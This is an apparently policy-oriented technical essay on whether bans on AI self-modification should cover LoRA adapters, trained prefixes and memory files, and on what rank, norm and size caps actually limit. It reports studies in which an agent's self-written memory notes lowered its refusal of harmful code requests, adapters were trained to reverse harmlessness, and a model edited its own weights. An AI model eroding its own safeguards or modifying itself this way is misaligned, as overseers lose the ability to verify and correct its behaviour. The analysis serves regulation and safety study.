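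### The argument from prompts

The parameter test closes this loophole, and it also covers the harmless adapter that makes emails sound like their author. People who want adapters left out of a ban have an argument ready:

1. Text in a prompt changes a model's behavior, just as an adapter does.
2. A rule that covers adapters because they change behavior therefore covers prompts as well.
3. Adapters should therefore be exempt.

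The first premise is true, and more exactly than one might expect. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a layer's output as a particular rank-1 change to its weights. Attention comes first in a layer and passes a list of numbers to the feed-forward part. Call that list a when the text is absent and a + δ when it is present, and let W be the first feed-forward matrix. Then the change

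ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

does the work of the text, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose W is again the identity matrix from the start of this section, a = (1, 1), and a sentence in the prompt shifts the list to (3, 1), so δ = (2, 0). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Applying W + ΔW to (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which is also what the adapter produced.

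But the match holds only for that one list. For a token where attention passes on (1, −1), this ΔW adds nothing, while the adapter adds (−2, 0). Reproducing the effect of the prompt's sentence on that token would take a new ΔW. Dherin and colleagues point out that no single fixed update reproduces a prompt's effect exactly in an ordinary model. In a one-layer model that does linear regression, they could approximate the effect with a single update by averaging over many queries. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the exact result to the kind of layer used in Google's Gemma models. The server never computes these updates, which describe what the prompt does to the output, and no stored number changes.

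Prompts and weight changes can also replace each other in practice. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and had them write the task into the weights of a small model. In the runs that two Claude models finished, the edited model averaged 88.5 and 90.4 percent with no examples in its prompt. The unedited model scored 89.3 with the 16 examples in its prompt, and a LoRA trained on the same examples scored 87.9. The resemblance was partly superficial, though. When the researchers rephrased the task as a question and answer, one edited model fell to 13 percent, while the prompted model still scored 89.

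Text can change a model's general conduct too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of software repair tasks and save the strategies it learned as notes. With the weights unchanged, adding the notes lowered the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent and raised the rate at which it produced working harmful code from 0.6 percent to 20.6 percent. Conversely, *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that removing a memory that had gone bad sharply reduced an agent's unsafe answers.

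The second premise is also correct. If changed behavior is the whole reason for covering adapters, it is a reason for covering prompts.

The conclusion depends on two unstated premises. One is that a rule should never cover prompts. That is surely right for messages people type, since otherwise every message would count as modifying the AI. It is much less obvious for notes that an agent writes to itself and loads at every task. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the agent wrote the notes that weakened its own refusals, which is closer to self-modification in the everyday sense than any change a provider's training program makes to an adapter. Someone could accept the comparison and conclude that a ban should cover some memory files instead of exempting adapters.

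The argument also assumes, without saying so, that changed behavior is the only possible reason for a ban to cover adapters. People who want adapters covered usually give four other reasons: adapters last, they can do more than text can, they come from gradient training, and nobody can read them. If any of these distinguishes adapters from prompts, a rule can be based on it, and the argument fails. The trained prefix and the memory file are good test cases because each shares some features with an adapter and some with a typed message.

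### Whether adapters differ from prompts in kind

Persistence is the weakest of the four. Unlike a typed message, an adapter outlasts the conversation, but so do a memory file and a trained prefix, and all three stay in storage until someone deletes them. An adapter generated afresh for each request doesn't last as long as a memory file. A rule based on persistence would therefore cover the notes a chatbot keeps about a user's diet and might miss some adapters. It could still be a good rule for someone who worries that changes accumulate.

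Capacity does better in theory. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a small network that has learned to predict tosses of coins with any bias, and now has to predict tosses when there are only two kinds of coin. No series of tosses in its input can make its predictions optimal. A trained prefix helps, but can't make them optimal either. Training the weights can go further, because it changes how the network learns from each toss. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced trained prefixes, ranks three inputs by how much they can make a model do, from least to most: ordinary text, trained word vectors and a full prefix.

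The order is less clear in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found in experiments that a prefix considerably changed which parts of the text a model attends to, contrary to a common view that it cannot. The change was larger when the prefix was longer relative to the input. *Cartridges* (2025) compared prefixes with LoRAs as ways to store the same documents, and the prefixes did better, including on tasks outside the training material.

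In *LatentSkill* (2026), instructions worked better as an adapter than as text in the prompt. The paper tested the same written guidance in both forms, using a network to generate a LoRA from the text. On ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, the model completed 52.9 percent of familiar tasks with the text and 74.3 percent with the adapter. Some of that gain may come from the expert demonstrations used to train the generating network. But training all of the model's weights on the same demonstrations, with the text still in the prompt, raised the completion rate to only 53.6 percent.

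Adapters don't have to hold much, either. Some of Morris and colleagues' adapters take up only 26 bytes. Capacity is therefore a matter of degree. It could justify a limit on how powerful an added component may be, but it doesn't separate adapters from prefixes or memory files.

Another test would count a change as a modification only if it came from gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting parameters to reduce error. This test sorts adapters, trained prefixes and memory files as the parameter test does, because the first two are usually trained this way and a memory file isn't. But it excludes adapters that another network generates. Augenstein and colleagues' hypernetwork, for example, produces an adapter on the phone without gradient training. If one user's LoRA file were trained and another's generated, the two could have the same size and format and much the same effect, yet the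 test would count only the first as a modification.

It also misses the clearest example of self-modification so far. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a limited number of test runs. The software blocked gradients and optimizers. The model examined where its answers went wrong, wrote new values into its weights, and compared the edited version with the original. It could then submit or withdraw the edit, and it withdrew in five of the first eight sessions under the stricter procedure. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new math problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

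One of the tools in those sessions replaces a matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, where u is a unit vector and α sets how much of the output along u to remove. This change has rank 1, so the model could have saved it as an adapter, with B = −αu and A = uᵀW, and left the base file unchanged. A ban that defined modification as gradient updates would allow both versions of this self-edit, while one that defined it as changing the base file would prohibit only the version that overwrote the weights.

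The last difference, readability, is the strongest. Anyone can open a memory file, find a sentence such as "the user prefers not to see safety warnings", and delete it. Each vector in a trained prefix has a nearest word in the model's vocabulary, but *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) shows that those words can be worthless as an explanation of what the prefix does. For a given task, the researchers could find trained prompts whose nearest words spelled out almost any text they chose, with accuracy within 2 percent of the best. The problem got worse with larger models and longer prompts.

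Adapters are about as hard to read. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues tried to recover the written instructions behind an adapter. Their best method attached the adapter to its base model and trained a small additional module to make the adapted model write out the instructions. It recovered 39 to 44 percent of the key instructions when training had stored the text of the instructions in the adapter. For adapters trained only on behavior, the trained modules recovered 1 to 2 percent. Per-user adapters are usually trained on behavior, because they learn from what someone wrote or chose, and the preferences behind those choices may never have been written down.

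Better methods may narrow the gap, though the two described here are less dependable for an inspector than reading a text file. For the harder kind of adapter, the same team had an AI agent run the base and adapted models side by side and describe where they differed. On ALFWorld, instructions based on these descriptions recovered 58 to 71 percent of the adapter's benefit. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, a LoRA that trains a fine-tuned model to answer questions about how it has changed.

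A rule could therefore cover any set of numbers that steers a model's outputs and that people cannot read as text, whether the numbers came from gradient training, another network or the model itself. It would cover adapters and trained prefixes but not memory files. The argument from prompts doesn't apply to such a rule, because the rule doesn't assume that only adapters change behavior.

However, a reviewer can read a file without knowing how it will affect the agent. The notes in Shao and colleagues' experiment were plain text about repairing software, and a reviewer might well have approved them. To find out whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests, a regulator has to test it with its memory loaded, as it would with an adapter.

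## What an adapter's rank limits

Testing how every adapter changes a model's behavior is slow, so a drafter might prefer to limit rank, which an inspector can check from the shapes of A and B in the adapter file. A rule such as "no adapter above rank 16" is also short and hard to misread. It would strictly limit what an adapter can do to a single matrix, but it would limit the whole model's behavior much less and would not limit the strength of the change.

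### In one matrix

A rank-8 adapter on a frozen 4,096-by-4,096 matrix computes its correction from only eight numbers, which A produces from the input. For inputs in a space of at least 4,088 dimensions, all eight numbers are zero, so the correction is zero too. The correction is always a weighted sum of B's eight columns, so it can change the layer's output only within an eight-dimensional space.

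This rules out some changes. For example, negating the matrix's output would require an update of −2W, which normally has rank 4,096.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks*, call the limit on inputs "orthogonal blindness". They show that a network whose hidden layer has only a low-rank matrix can't approximate functions that vary along the input directions the matrix maps to zero. A layer with an adapter is less limited, because W still passes those directions on and only the correction leaves them out.

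### In the layers after it

The correction soon spreads beyond eight dimensions. Suppose a rank-1 adapter adds t × (1, 1) to the base model's list (−1, −3), where t is the number the adapter computes from the input. The next step is a ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With t = 0 the result is (0, 0), with t = 2 it is (1, 0), and with t = 4 it is (3, 1). The corrections all lay on one line before the ReLU, but (1, 0) and (3, 1) point in different directions. In a list of thousands of numbers that become positive at different values of t, the results can spread over thousands of dimensions.

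Attention then carries the change from one token to others. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes an analysis in which low-rank changes to attention matrices left token groupings stable in the short term but led to very different representations in the long term.

An adapter also updates many matrices. A model with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices in each has 224 low-rank updates, most of which act on lists that earlier updates have already changed. The ranks of these updates can add up even without any nonlinear step. Suppose two layers each multiply by the 2 × 2 identity matrix. One rank-1 update makes the first layer double the first number, and another makes the second layer triple the second number. Together the layers now turn (1, 1) into (2, 3), and the product of their matrices has changed by a matrix of rank 2.

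### Zeng and Lee's theorems

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how far this adding up can go. They begin with a linear network, which has no nonlinear steps, so its L layers are equivalent to one matrix, the product of their weights. Each layer gets an adapter of rank R, and the goal is to bring the product to a target matrix of the same size. E is the target minus the original product.

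Their result is about singular values. A matrix stretches inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts, from largest to smallest, are its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The largest is the matrix's norm, and the number of singular values above zero is its rank. Zeng and Lee proved that the best possible adapters miss the target by exactly

σ_(RL+1)(E),

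the singular value of E that comes just after the first RL. The error here is the norm of the remaining difference.

The adapted product minus the frozen one is a sum of L terms, one for each layer's update. A product's rank never exceeds that of any factor, so each term has rank at most R and the sum has rank at most RL. By a classical theorem, no matrix of rank at most RL comes closer to E than σ_(RL+1)(E), so adapters can't do better than that. To show that adapters can reach this bound, Zeng and Lee split the best rank-RL approximation of E into L pieces of rank R. They then solve for each layer's adapter in turn, multiplying by the inverses of the surrounding layers to undo their effect.

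Those inverses have to exist, so every frozen matrix must be invertible, as must the sum of the frozen product and the best rank-r approximation of E, for every r up to R(L − 1). Matrices with randomly drawn entries meet these conditions with probability 1. Chen and colleagues object that conditions of this kind cannot be verified for a given model.

For 32 layers of width 4,096, E has at most 4,096 nonzero singular values. At rank 128, RL is 32 × 128 = 4,096, enough to cover them all, so the match is exact. At rank 8, RL is 256 and the error is the 257th singular value of E, which may be tiny or large depending on the target.

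Each adapter has 2 × 128 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 parameters, so the 32 adapters have about 33.6 million in all. That is twice as many as the target matrix has, even though the rank in each layer is only 128, which is low relative to the matrix's width of 4,096.

For ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee assign several layers of the frozen network to each layer of the target. If the frozen network has 32 layers of width 4,096 and the target has 4 layers, each target layer gets a group of eight. They assume that inputs are bounded, so they can raise the biases in the first seven layers of each group until the ReLUs there never receive a negative number. Those ReLUs then change nothing, and the group behaves like a linear network except at its last layer. If both networks have random weights, the rank needed is the width divided by the number of layers in each group, or 4,096 / 8 = 512. A lower rank is enough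 if the frozen network starts out close to the target. If the target also has 32 layers, each gets only one frozen layer, and the theorem may require rank 4,096, which is full rank and therefore no restriction.

Zeng and Lee give an upper limit on the average error for adapters below the required rank. The limit depends on the leftover singular values and on the size of the target's weights raised to powers that grow with the target's depth, so it can be loose. In their tests on networks of width 16, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as the theorem predicts, and pretrained frozen models needed a lower rank. For ReLU networks at low ranks, ordinary training found better adapters than the ones in the proof.

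Which layers are trained also matters. Zeng and Lee proved that fully retraining every layer except the first in a ReLU network with random weights can't make it match even a one-layer target, but adding low-rank adapters to every layer can.

People might cite their transformer theorem against a rank cap. It shows that adapters can turn one transformer into any other of the same size if the adapters' rank is at least half the embedding size, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Most of the adapters go on attention matrices. The theorem requires invertibility conditions and retrained biases, and it assumes a transformer without skip connections. These connections add a layer's input to its output, and practically every language model has them.

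For a model of width 4,096, half the embedding size is 2,048. An adapter of that rank on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters, as many as the matrix itself. The theorem therefore does not show that small adapters can replace one model with another.

### Lower ranks

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers networks in which each layer's matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a low-rank part, much as a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. With enough layers, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, even if every low-rank part has rank 1.

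The theorem can require many layers. Chen and colleagues calculated exactly how many it takes to reproduce a given square matrix W. The number is the lowest rank that can be left by subtracting a nonzero multiple of the identity from W, divided by r and rounded up. For a typical dense matrix of width 4,096 and r = 8, that is 512 layers with about 36 million parameters in total, compared with under 17 million in the original matrix. With fewer layers, some error always remains. An adapter can't add layers to a deployed model, so this theorem doesn't show that a rank-1 adapter can turn a 32-layer model into anything its owner wants.

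A rank cap therefore excludes some targets. But people who train adapters usually want certain outputs on certain inputs, which can take much less rank than reproducing an arbitrary network.

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts with the case where only one matrix is adapted and its inputs during training span s dimensions. If an update of any rank is changed to ignore everything outside those dimensions, the model's outputs on the training data stay exactly the same, and the changed update has rank at most s. The paper extends this reasoning to several layers of attention and derives tighter limits there.

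Nguyen-Chi and colleagues compare their work with an earlier result by Jang and colleagues (2024), who treated the model's outputs as if they changed in proportion to its weights. For N training examples with one output number each, Jang and colleagues found that at least one best solution has a rank r where r(r + 1)/2 is at most N. Rank 44 is therefore enough for 1,000 examples. A language model produces a probability for every possible token, so the rank given by this formula would be much higher.

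In these results, the rank an adapter needs depends on how much data it has to fit, not on the data's content. By this reasoning, a thousand examples of a model complying with requests it used to refuse need no more rank than a thousand examples of somebody's email style. But the theorems show only that a good low-rank solution exists. Training may fail to find it, and two updates that agree on the training data can behave differently elsewhere.

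Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, asks how closely a rank-r update can reproduce a known, larger update to one attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part. The answer depends on the inputs, because a large part of the update may have no effect if the task's inputs never use that direction, while a smaller part may affect nearly every input. Conangla Planes therefore weights the update by how much the task uses each direction, and calls what remains after the best rank-r approximation T_r. The error is the difference between the head's attention probabilities under the two updates, measured by average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is at most the smaller of T_r/4 and √(2T_r).

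There is also a lower limit, so too low a rank leaves an unavoidable error in that head. But the two limits can be far apart, with a ratio of about 20,000 for one plausible set of constants. They cover only how the head distributes its attention, and later layers may amplify or cancel the error. A regulator could not use this method to choose a cap in advance, because it requires the target update and a sample of the task's inputs.

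### Rank and norm

Rank counts the directions in which an update acts, without measuring how far it moves anything along them. Let u and v be lists of length 1, in the geometric sense, and consider the update

c × uvᵀ.

For unit vectors u and v, the update c·uvᵀ adds c(v·x)u to the output for an input x, where v·x is the component of x along v. The update has rank 1 for any nonzero c, and its norm is |c|.

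Suppose W is the identity and the input is v. With c = 0.01, the output is v + 0.01u, almost the same as the base model's. With c = 1,000, it is v + 1,000u. Most models then rescale the output to a standard size before the next layer, so the rank-1 adapter has replaced nearly all of the original signal for that input with u.

At the other extreme, an update of 0.001 times the identity matrix has rank 4,096 but lengthens every input by only a tenth of a percent. A rule against adapters above rank 16 would prohibit this update and allow the one that wipes out the signal.

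The constant α in the LoRA formula multiplies the product of B and A, so a provider can double the norm by doubling α, without changing A, B or the rank. A norm cap would therefore have to apply to the whole term (α/r)BA as the server uses it. Separate limits on A and B would be a poor substitute, since multiplying A by ten and dividing B by ten changes both matrices but not the adapter's effect.

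Developers can build a norm cap into training. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) treats rank and norm as separate measures of an update's size and limits both. Its method computes A and B from other trained matrices, using a formula that keeps every singular value of the update below a chosen ceiling throughout training. The formula can produce every update within the limits. On math and coding tasks, language models trained this way did about as well as or better than those trained with other LoRA methods, and they were less sensitive to the training settings. In tests on image models, the capped adapters caused less forgetting of what the base model had learned. This is some evidence that a norm cap protects a model's other abilities, but the method does not guarantee it.

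### From one layer to the whole model

In one layer, a norm cap gives a guarantee for every possible input. Call the update S. The adapted layer outputs (W + S)x and the base layer outputs Wx, so the difference is Sx. The norm ‖S‖ is by definition the most that S can stretch any input, which gives

‖(W + S)x − Wx‖ = ‖Sx‖ ≤ ‖S‖ × ‖x‖.

*Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) notes that the limit can't be improved without knowing more about x, because an input along the direction that S stretches most reaches the limit exactly.

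The length of x is also limited, because models usually normalize a list before passing it to attention. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) shows that this caps the list's length, however large it was before. At width 4,096, if the learned scaling factors are at most 1 and nothing else is added, the length is at most √4,096 = 64. An update of norm 0.01 can then change the matrix's output by at most 0.64.

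The trouble begins in the next layer, which receives a changed input. If it stretches differences by up to K, and its own update adds ‖S‖ × ‖x‖, then the difference after that layer is at most

K × (difference before) + ‖S‖ × ‖x‖.

Repeating this through the network multiplies the first layer's contribution by K repeatedly. Skip connections make K large even when no block enlarges a difference by itself, because adding a block's output to its input can still double the difference, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks, counting attention and feed-forward parts separately. A change of 0.64 in the first block could therefore grow to 0.64 × 2⁶³, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, by the last.

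But the model also normalizes its final vector. If that vector's length is at most 64, two versions of it can't be more than 128 apart no matter how the weights change, so the calculated limit is correct but useless.

Real networks stay far below such limits, because the worst case requires every layer's change to point in exactly the direction that the next layer enlarges most. Newhouse and colleagues measured this gap in transformers trained with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. They calculated the bound by combining limits for the separate parts. They had to modify attention, because the standard form has no such limit over all possible inputs, and they removed the normalization steps. A model with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly. To match the ordinary model's 39 percent, they had to let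 the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest number computed inside that model, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160.

The bound concerns changes to the input rather than the weights, but the two are closely related because changing an early layer's weights changes the input to the layers after it.

Emadi recently tightened parts of the calculation by finding the exact sensitivity of softmax, the step that turns attention scores into probabilities, and deriving limits for a whole layer that don't grow with the length of the text. The exact sensitivity can still be high. In three models of 774 million weights, attention became much more concentrated early in training, but at least half of the sampled rows in each layer stayed near the maximum sensitivity. Emadi also warns that limits on each layer don't give a limit on the whole network.

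Conangla Planes's result also bounds how much an adapter changes a head's attention, given how much it changes the head's attention scores. If the score changes form a vector of Euclidean length d, after removing any shift common to all of them, the KL divergence between the old and new attention is at most the smaller of d²/4 and √2 × d. A change of length 0.2 therefore produces a divergence of at most 0.01. The bound holds for any input, but for one head only.

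*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on making models' predictions more robust, calls the layer-by-layer method "explicit but conservative" and proposes a local alternative. This method takes the rate at which an output score changes as the weights start to move, multiplies it by the size of the update, and adds a term for curvature. The resulting bound can be much smaller than the layer-by-layer one, but it applies to only one input at a time and requires a limit on the curvature, which is hard to get for a large model. Since an inspector would have to run the model on each input to use this method, they could just as well load the adapter and check the answers directly.

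### What a rank cap and a norm cap would guarantee

A regulator could enforce either cap without seeing the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a changed model differs from a trusted base only by an update within a stated rank or norm. For the rank test, the provider commits to the weights and to the r pieces of the update, and the inspector checks that they agree at a random point. With matrices up to 4,096 wide, the chance that a false claim passes is below 1 in 2²⁴³. The norm test uses random projections and allows a margin above the stated limit. The researchers tried a prototype on GPT-2. An exact rank test would probably reject an adapter within the limit if the provider had merged it into 16-bit weights, because the rounding errors are not low-rank.

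If an adapter's rank is capped at r, its correction to each adapted matrix's output depends on at most r numbers computed from the input and changes that output in at most r independent directions. The cap also limits the number of parameters if the rule specifies which matrices a provider may adapt. It does not limit the strength of the correction, and if it applies to each adapter separately, the combined rank of successive adapters can exceed r.

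A norm cap guarantees that, for any input, an adapter changes a matrix's output by at most the cap times the input vector's length. A low enough cap therefore prevents the adapter from overwhelming the original signal.

Together the two caps guarantee slightly more. If inputs of a fixed length pointed in random directions, a rank-8 update to a matrix of width 4,096 would cause a root-mean-square change in the output of at most √(8/4,096), or about 4 percent, of the worst case. But the inputs to a language model's layers are far from random, and training adjusts A to pick out the directions that matter for the task.

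Neither cap guarantees that the model behaves as it did before. When a model responds to a dangerous request, it may give nearly equal scores to a first word that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the scores are 5.00 and 4.99, a shift of 0.02 reverses their order, and the rest of the reply follows from the word chosen. A small update can also improve performance across a set of tasks, as Abacus.AI's merged adapter did in coding. Shang and colleagues state that an update can comply with their limits without being benign, and they expect a regulator to test behavior as well.

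An update's norm, the root of the sum of its squared entries, can still help an inspector decide which adapters to test first. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison of adapters all trained to reverse a model's harmlessness. Ranking them by norm gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often the model complied with harmful requests (correlation of about 0.99). The inspector would have to know what kind of adapter each one was, since a large update that teaches a model legal vocabulary may be harmless.

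## What an adapter's size limits

Besides rank and norm, an inspector can easily check the size of an adapter file. There are at most 2^b different files of b bits, so they can produce at most 2^b different adapted models if the base model and serving software are fixed.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris and colleagues, describes an adapter made of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits (26 bytes) in total. It selects one of 2²⁰⁸ possible models, about 4 × 10⁶², but holds only about as much information as 26 characters of plain text. Whatever the training data contained, nobody can recover more than 208 bits of it from the file. A random eight-digit number carries log₂(10⁸) ≈ 26.6 bits, so the adapter can store at most seven such numbers.

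The count does not limit how far any of those models departs from the base. A one-bit adapter could make the server run the approved model if the bit is 0 and a completely different model if it is 1. The second model is stored in the serving software, which is held fixed in the count, so a rule that caps adapter size also has to specify what a provider may keep outside the file. Even without a second model, a small adapter can have a huge norm, since a single BF16 number can be as large as 3 × 10³⁸.

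### How many bits a parameter holds

Training stores fewer than 16 bits of useful information in each 16-bit parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much it stores in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 options. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and knowledge of language doesn't help predict it. If the adapted model could encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter had to hold the other 404.

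On a small model of 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for training all the weights. How much an adapter stored depended on its placement as well as its parameter count. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters, the one on feed-forward matrices stored about 50% more than the one on attention matrices. Trained prompt vectors of about the same total size stored only 0.19 bits per parameter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, a rank-1 adapter with 1.15 million parameters reached 2.0 bits per parameter and was still improving when training stopped.

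A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, which would hold 6 million bits at 2 bits each. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text carries about 1 bit per token, since a language model can already predict most of it. At that rate, the adapter could hold the content of about 6 million tokens, or about 45 long novels. Personal text has more names and numbers and would take more bits per token, but rank 1 is still hardly a tight limit on what an adapter can store about one user.

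How much of an adapter's capacity is used depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When they planted secret numbers in some of the training answers, supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it rewards only answers the model produces, and the model almost never guessed a secret. Since per-user adapters usually come from supervised fine-tuning, a provider should expect them to contain pieces of the user's history.

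### Why reinforcement learning needs little room

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. The supervised fine-tuning experiments used one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. In these experiments, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace until the data exceeded their capacity, which happened sooner at lower ranks. After that, they learned more slowly but did not level off at a fixed error.

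Rank made little or no difference in reinforcement learning. On two sets of math problems, with a reward for each correct answer, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. An 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on a larger, harder set improved almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full fine-tuning. Its scores were also about the same on problems outside the training data from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

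The lab had expected this from a count of bits. In the kind of reinforcement learning it used, each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction comes from the text that the model has just written, and only the number depends on the reward. If the reward is simply right or wrong, an answer can teach the model at most about one bit about what the trainer wants. With 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, the whole run supplies at most

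10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits,

while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. Supervised fine-tuning supplies information with every token of the desired output, which can be a thousand times as much per answer.

The figure of 320,000 is an upper limit. If all 32 answers to a problem are wrong, subtracting their average reward leaves zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The lab also notes that the one-bit estimate may apply only to this family of algorithms. A model trained to predict its surroundings could learn far more from each attempt.

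*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested the reasoning behind the count. If bits determine the rank needed, a reward on every token should require a higher rank than one reward per answer. But rank 1 matched full fine-tuning with one reward per answer, per reasoning step and per token. Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not set the rank needed. However, each run covered only 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens. Even at one bit per token, that is at most 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on that model has about a million parameters, enough for roughly 2 million bits, so the runs may not have filled it.

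The low requirement may extend beyond math. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning at training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on human preferences.

### Thirteen parameters

At rank 1, the lowest possible, an ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B still has 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues used far fewer with a method they call TinyLoRA.

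It starts from the directions in which the frozen matrix W already stretches its inputs most. The method keeps the top r of them, usually two, and freezes them. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, then trains only a small r-by-r table that says how to mix those directions, which takes four numbers per matrix when r is 2. TinyLoRA does not train the table directly. It draws u random tables P₁ to P_u once, freezes them too, and trains only how much of each to use:

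ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here V holds the chosen input directions, U holds the matching output directions, and Σ holds the amounts of stretching. Only the v's are trained. Many matrices can share one set of v's. If every matrix in the model shares the same set, the entire adapter is u numbers, and u can be as small as one.

The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems, rewarding each exactly correct answer. Accuracy on separate problems rose from 76 percent to 91 percent with 13 parameters and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 percent and 84 percent with the same numbers of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model produced four answers to each problem in each of three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. The 13-parameter adapter kept at most 208 of them.

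The paper's results for harder problems come from a second training run, on competition mathematics:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from one correct answer to about five out of 30. Across all six benchmarks, this achieved two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

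The GSM8K baseline in this table is 88.2 percent, although the paper gives 76 percent for the same model elsewhere. Measured from the higher baseline, 13 parameters add less than 4 points instead of 15. The first and last rows come from another team's work, so differences in testing may account for part of the gains.

Test conditions can change a model's score by more than 20 percentage points. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training, on GSM8K. The model scored 64.9 percent when the software picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and 88.0 percent when the software always picked the most likely token (greedy decoding).

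Their 2,098 training runs on 10 models also show how much TinyLoRA's results depend on the model it adapts. With four parameters or fewer, it changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. The large gains came on Qwen2.5 base models and their math versions. Qwen's instruction-trained models, the kind in the table above, gained little at any adapter size. However, Kulkarni and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed about three times that for competition problems. The longer limit leaves more room for a model that has learned to reason at length.

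Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 percent of full fine-tuning performance. They suggest that training a handful of parameters may be enough to adapt models with trillions of weights to many tasks. If so, a fixed cap on adapter size would become less restrictive as base models grow.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

The methods of school mathematics can't fit into 26 bytes, so nearly all of the skill must already be in the base model. Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge is stored there and training changes only the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions. An instruction as short as "work step by step", which takes 17 bytes, can do that.

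With 16 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's sampled accuracy on GSM8K by 12.7 points but its greedy accuracy by only 0.5. The model's most likely answer was usually right before training, and the adapter mostly made it give that answer more consistently.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) took text written by a base model and checked, at each position, whether a version trained by reinforcement learning would have chosen a different next token. In four pairs of models, the trained version did so at 1 to 4 percent of positions, mostly where the base model was unsure how to go on. The new choice was almost always among the base model's top five and ranked about second on average.

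The researchers then let the base model write and swapped in the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy, which was almost guaranteed with greedy decoding because the resulting text is what the trained model would have written. It is more informative that few swaps were needed and that random swaps didn't help. In a separate test, a rank-32 adapter that learned to imitate the trained model on just 100 problems matched its accuracy on two benchmarks.

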